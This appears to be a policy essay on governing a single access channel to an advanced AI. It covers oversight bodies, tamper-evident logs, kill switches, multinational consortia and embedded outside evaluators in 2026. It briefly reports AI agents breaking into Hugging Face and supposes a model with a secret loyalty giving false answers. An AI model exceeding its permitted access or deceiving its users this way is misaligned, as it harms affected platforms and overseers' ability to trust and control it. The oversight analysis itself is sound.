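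If the board and the agency both ignored signs that the system was dangerous, the safety commission could stop it without them. The commission could also misuse this power, for example by threatening to switch off an AI that hospitals need, so it should have to publish its reasons within a day and defend them in court.

The records office would be an ideal place to spy on everyone's questions. The founders could encrypt the log and give the key to somebody else, so that the office's software can compare two texts but its staff can't read them. The staff would still see who asked each question and when.

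All four bodies could do their work faithfully and still pass on a false answer from a model with a secret loyalty. The division also depends on who makes the appointments, since a party that controls parliament and picks the judges could have allies in every body within a few years. Dividing control also makes the channel less reliable, because the board, the agency and the records office must all be working before a question can go through. If each is independently unavailable 1% of the time, the channel is unavailable about 3% of the time.

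### Criteria, appeals, records and emergencies

If the access board's rules were secret, it could refuse critics for years and nobody outside could show that it had broken them. Published criteria would state which institutions may apply, for what purposes, and how long the board may take to decide. Publishing them adds no delay, but dishonest applicants can use them to work out what to pretend. The board can reduce that risk by publishing who qualifies while keeping secret how it recognises a dangerous question.

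A right of appeal takes more work. If the facility gets 200 requests a week and refuses 20% of them, and a quarter of the refused applicants appeal, the appeal panel has ten cases a week, which is full-time work at half a day each. The panel's members must also read the sensitive questions, so more people could leak them. An applicant stays shut out while the panel deliberates, so a captor who only wants to delay a rival's work can succeed even if he loses the appeal. To discourage this, any request that the board hasn't answered by its deadline could go straight to the panel.

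The log needs protection from the people who keep it. A program can compute a short fingerprint from any text, and changing a single letter produces a different fingerprint. If each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, anyone who alters an entry from March has to recompute every later fingerprint to hide the change. The records office could do that because it controls the log, so it should send the latest fingerprint every evening to several outsiders, such as a university, a newspaper and a foreign court. If the office then rewrote earlier entries, the log's fingerprints would no longer match the outsiders' copies.

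The fingerprints add almost no delay and reveal nothing useful about the questions. They also make it less risky to delete old entries for privacy. If the office deletes the text after 30 days but keeps the fingerprints, the ministry can still prove a year later that its own copy of an answer is genuine. But the method can't detect an exchange that never entered the log, so even an accurate log is little use if the director has a second terminal.

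Emergency access gives up secrecy and caution for speed. Two keyholders could approve urgent questions for 48 hours, after which the records office would send every exchange to the appeal panel. The panel would publish how many exchanges there were and whether the emergency was real. This review could deter people who expect to face the consequences, but it could not take back a pathogen design the system had already provided. A director who declares an emergency every month should need the panel's agreement before using emergency access again.

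### Sharing the facility among governments

One government could still fill all these bodies with its own appointees over time, or send its police into the building. Some writers have proposed putting advanced AI under several governments at once.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make the proposal closest to a single channel in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A treaty would make one facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, the only place in the world where anyone could train an AI using more than a set amount of computing power. The facility would not be connected to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison if they leaked secrets. The consortium would check its results for danger before releasing them, and the member states would share the benefits.

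The consortium would give access to scientists chosen for their expertise and screened for conflicts of interest and security risks, and it would try to include many nationalities. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries may weaken security. They propose that many countries take part in the ban on outside training, but that only a few people take part in the most advanced research. Most members would therefore give up their own frontier AI in return for benefits from a building that their citizens might never enter.

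*Taking control* (2023), which describes the same consortium, claims it would give the world democratic oversight, with world leaders and AI experts deciding when a development is safe. Neither account gives the rules that would make the oversight democratic, such as how members vote or how they could dismiss a director who favoured one of them. A dissatisfied member could presumably leave the treaty and start training again, but that would damage the ban the consortium exists to enforce.

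Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invite other countries, including China, to join. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to do other very large training runs without the project's permission.

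Votes would depend on shares in the project:

| Shareholders | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it hasn't attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and whether a country has lost its good standing. The United States could block any of these alone but would need support from others to pass one. All nine founders together have 67% of the vote, which is barely enough.

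A loophole in the draft treaty may let the United States make major decisions alone. Companies can buy shares but can't vote, and the draft doesn't specify whether their shares still count towards the total. If they don't, and companies buy 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, which is exactly the two-thirds needed for major decisions. The summary of the proposal prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out.

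Approving individual users isn't listed as a major decision, so the United States could presumably decide who may use the AI. Members could vote by a two-thirds majority to replace the company that builds the AI, but they can't remove the United States from control, because amending the treaty also takes two-thirds of the votes and the other members can't reach that without the United States. Forethought accepts this because the United States probably wouldn't join otherwise.

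The other founding countries would rely mostly on physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each country would also hold an encrypted part of the weights, perhaps through secret sharing, so none could restore the model from its own part. Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than a running one, because a data centre needs the complete weights to run it.

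If nine governments each have a switch, any one of them could also stop the system needlessly. If each independently has a 1% chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 8.6%. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this arrangement, and mentions a milder one in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Countries in good standing could also buy online access to some of the project's models, so only the models the project withheld could be behind a single channel.

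The votes would be fixed by treaty because, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains, a country could seize power by creating millions of digital citizens if votes followed population. One vote per country would avoid that, but would give a person in a small country at least a hundred times the influence of an American.

Citing two 2023 texts by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a looser network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Each laboratory would presumably admit its own users, and a shared governing body might remove a bad director by cutting off money or computing power, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't work out either rule. The network would have much the same advantages and risks as several separately run sites.

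### Outside evaluators in 2026

None of these international bodies exists, but outsiders have begun to examine frontier developers from within. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a company with about the same access as an employee.

When the nonprofit METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access and gave up any veto over its findings on risks and incidents, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

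On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal systems, from company computers and offices, for six staff; no customer data or model architecture | Its findings, minus redactions that it can question in public |
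| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and staff, for six people over four months | Two reports, minus confidential details |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models and tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve each member of a team and choose which employees it meets. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much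 of its criticism.

Even generous access may produce a report that the public can't check. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and explain that key findings were missing. These redactions are hard to reconcile with the narrow ones Anthropic described in October, unless METR did the work under different terms. Redactions had mattered much less to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers.

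Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would weaken an evaluation whatever the reason for the dismissals.

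Payment can also weaken auditors' independence. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. Parliament could avoid this problem at the example facility by fixing the auditors' budget several years ahead.

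On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the approach light.

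Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of its board committee by 31 January 2027. Most of the accord's outside checks were still promises in early December. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its four assessors towards its commitments. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so companies should at least no longer be able to choose whether to have one.

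These evaluators have only a partial share in one of the four powers, seeing what happens. They don't approve users, and none of the published terms lets them order a shutdown. A single channel would make it easier to review what happens, because human auditors could read every exchange at the example facility, which handles 200 questions a week. By contrast, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the AI analysis was often wrong or overconfident.

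### When the holder ignores the rules

A powerful enough holder can dismiss the auditors, ignore the appeal panel and unplug the recording device. Forethought considers an extreme case in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI could overpower every country outside it. The head of a private project might then start ignoring the board. Forethought claims only that the evidence can't rule this out, not that it will happen.

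Published criteria and appeals are useless against a holder strong enough to ignore them, but most holders start out weaker than that. Without a rule on terminals, a director can gradually capture the channel through an unlogged one and never have to decide to break a rule. Requiring the records office to approve every terminal makes his first small step a violation, while others can still stop him.

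The measures that last longest let other people act without the holder's permission. A country can switch off data centres on its own soil. A founder that withholds its part of the weights can stop the others from restarting a model, but not from using one that is already running. Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines can stop supplying a project, which limits its growth but leaves it with the chips it has. If the health ministry keeps its own vaccine scientists, it can refuse the director's bargain and do the work itself, though more slowly.

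Employees and courts can also resist capture of the channel. An operator who sees the director disconnect the log can resign and explain why, unless a confidentiality agreement stops him. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, and OpenAI can't end that case by changing its own policies. Courts offer this protection only while people, not AI systems, enforce their orders.

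Sharing power among governments helps for the same reason. Forethought argues that if one member becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. It also wants the first arrangement to be temporary, as Intelsat's was, with new terms after a set number of years. An expiry date helps only if it arrives while the project still needs its members' agreement. The draft treaty allows up to five years after AGI, and by then a project that had improved as fast as Forethought fears might no longer need to negotiate.

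Any power to resist can also be used as leverage. A government with a kill switch can use it to stop a dictator or to demand a better share of the profits. The founders would have to decide how widely to share such powers, since it is risky both to have nobody who can stop the facility and to have too many people who can.

The table sets the measures against four ways in which the channel can go wrong.

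| Measure | Outage | Breach | Operator error | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate bodies | Slightly worse | Helps against a lone insider | Helps | Helps if nobody appoints them all |
| Published criteria | No effect | Slightly worse | No effect | Exposes unfair refusals |
| Right of appeal | No effect | Slightly worse | Little effect | Helps excluded users, but slowly |
| Records with outside fingerprints | No effect | Helps trace misuse of known terminals | Reveals changed text, not false answers | Exposes altered answers |
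| Emergency access with later review | Helps if keyholders are absent | Worse while it lasts | Slightly worse | Worse if the director can declare emergencies |
| Outside evaluators | No effect | Slightly worse | Helps | Helps if they can publish |
| Kill switches in several countries | Worse | May interrupt a theft | Little effect | Lets others resist |
| Several laboratories | Helps | Worse | Helps users compare answers | Helps unless one authority controls them all |
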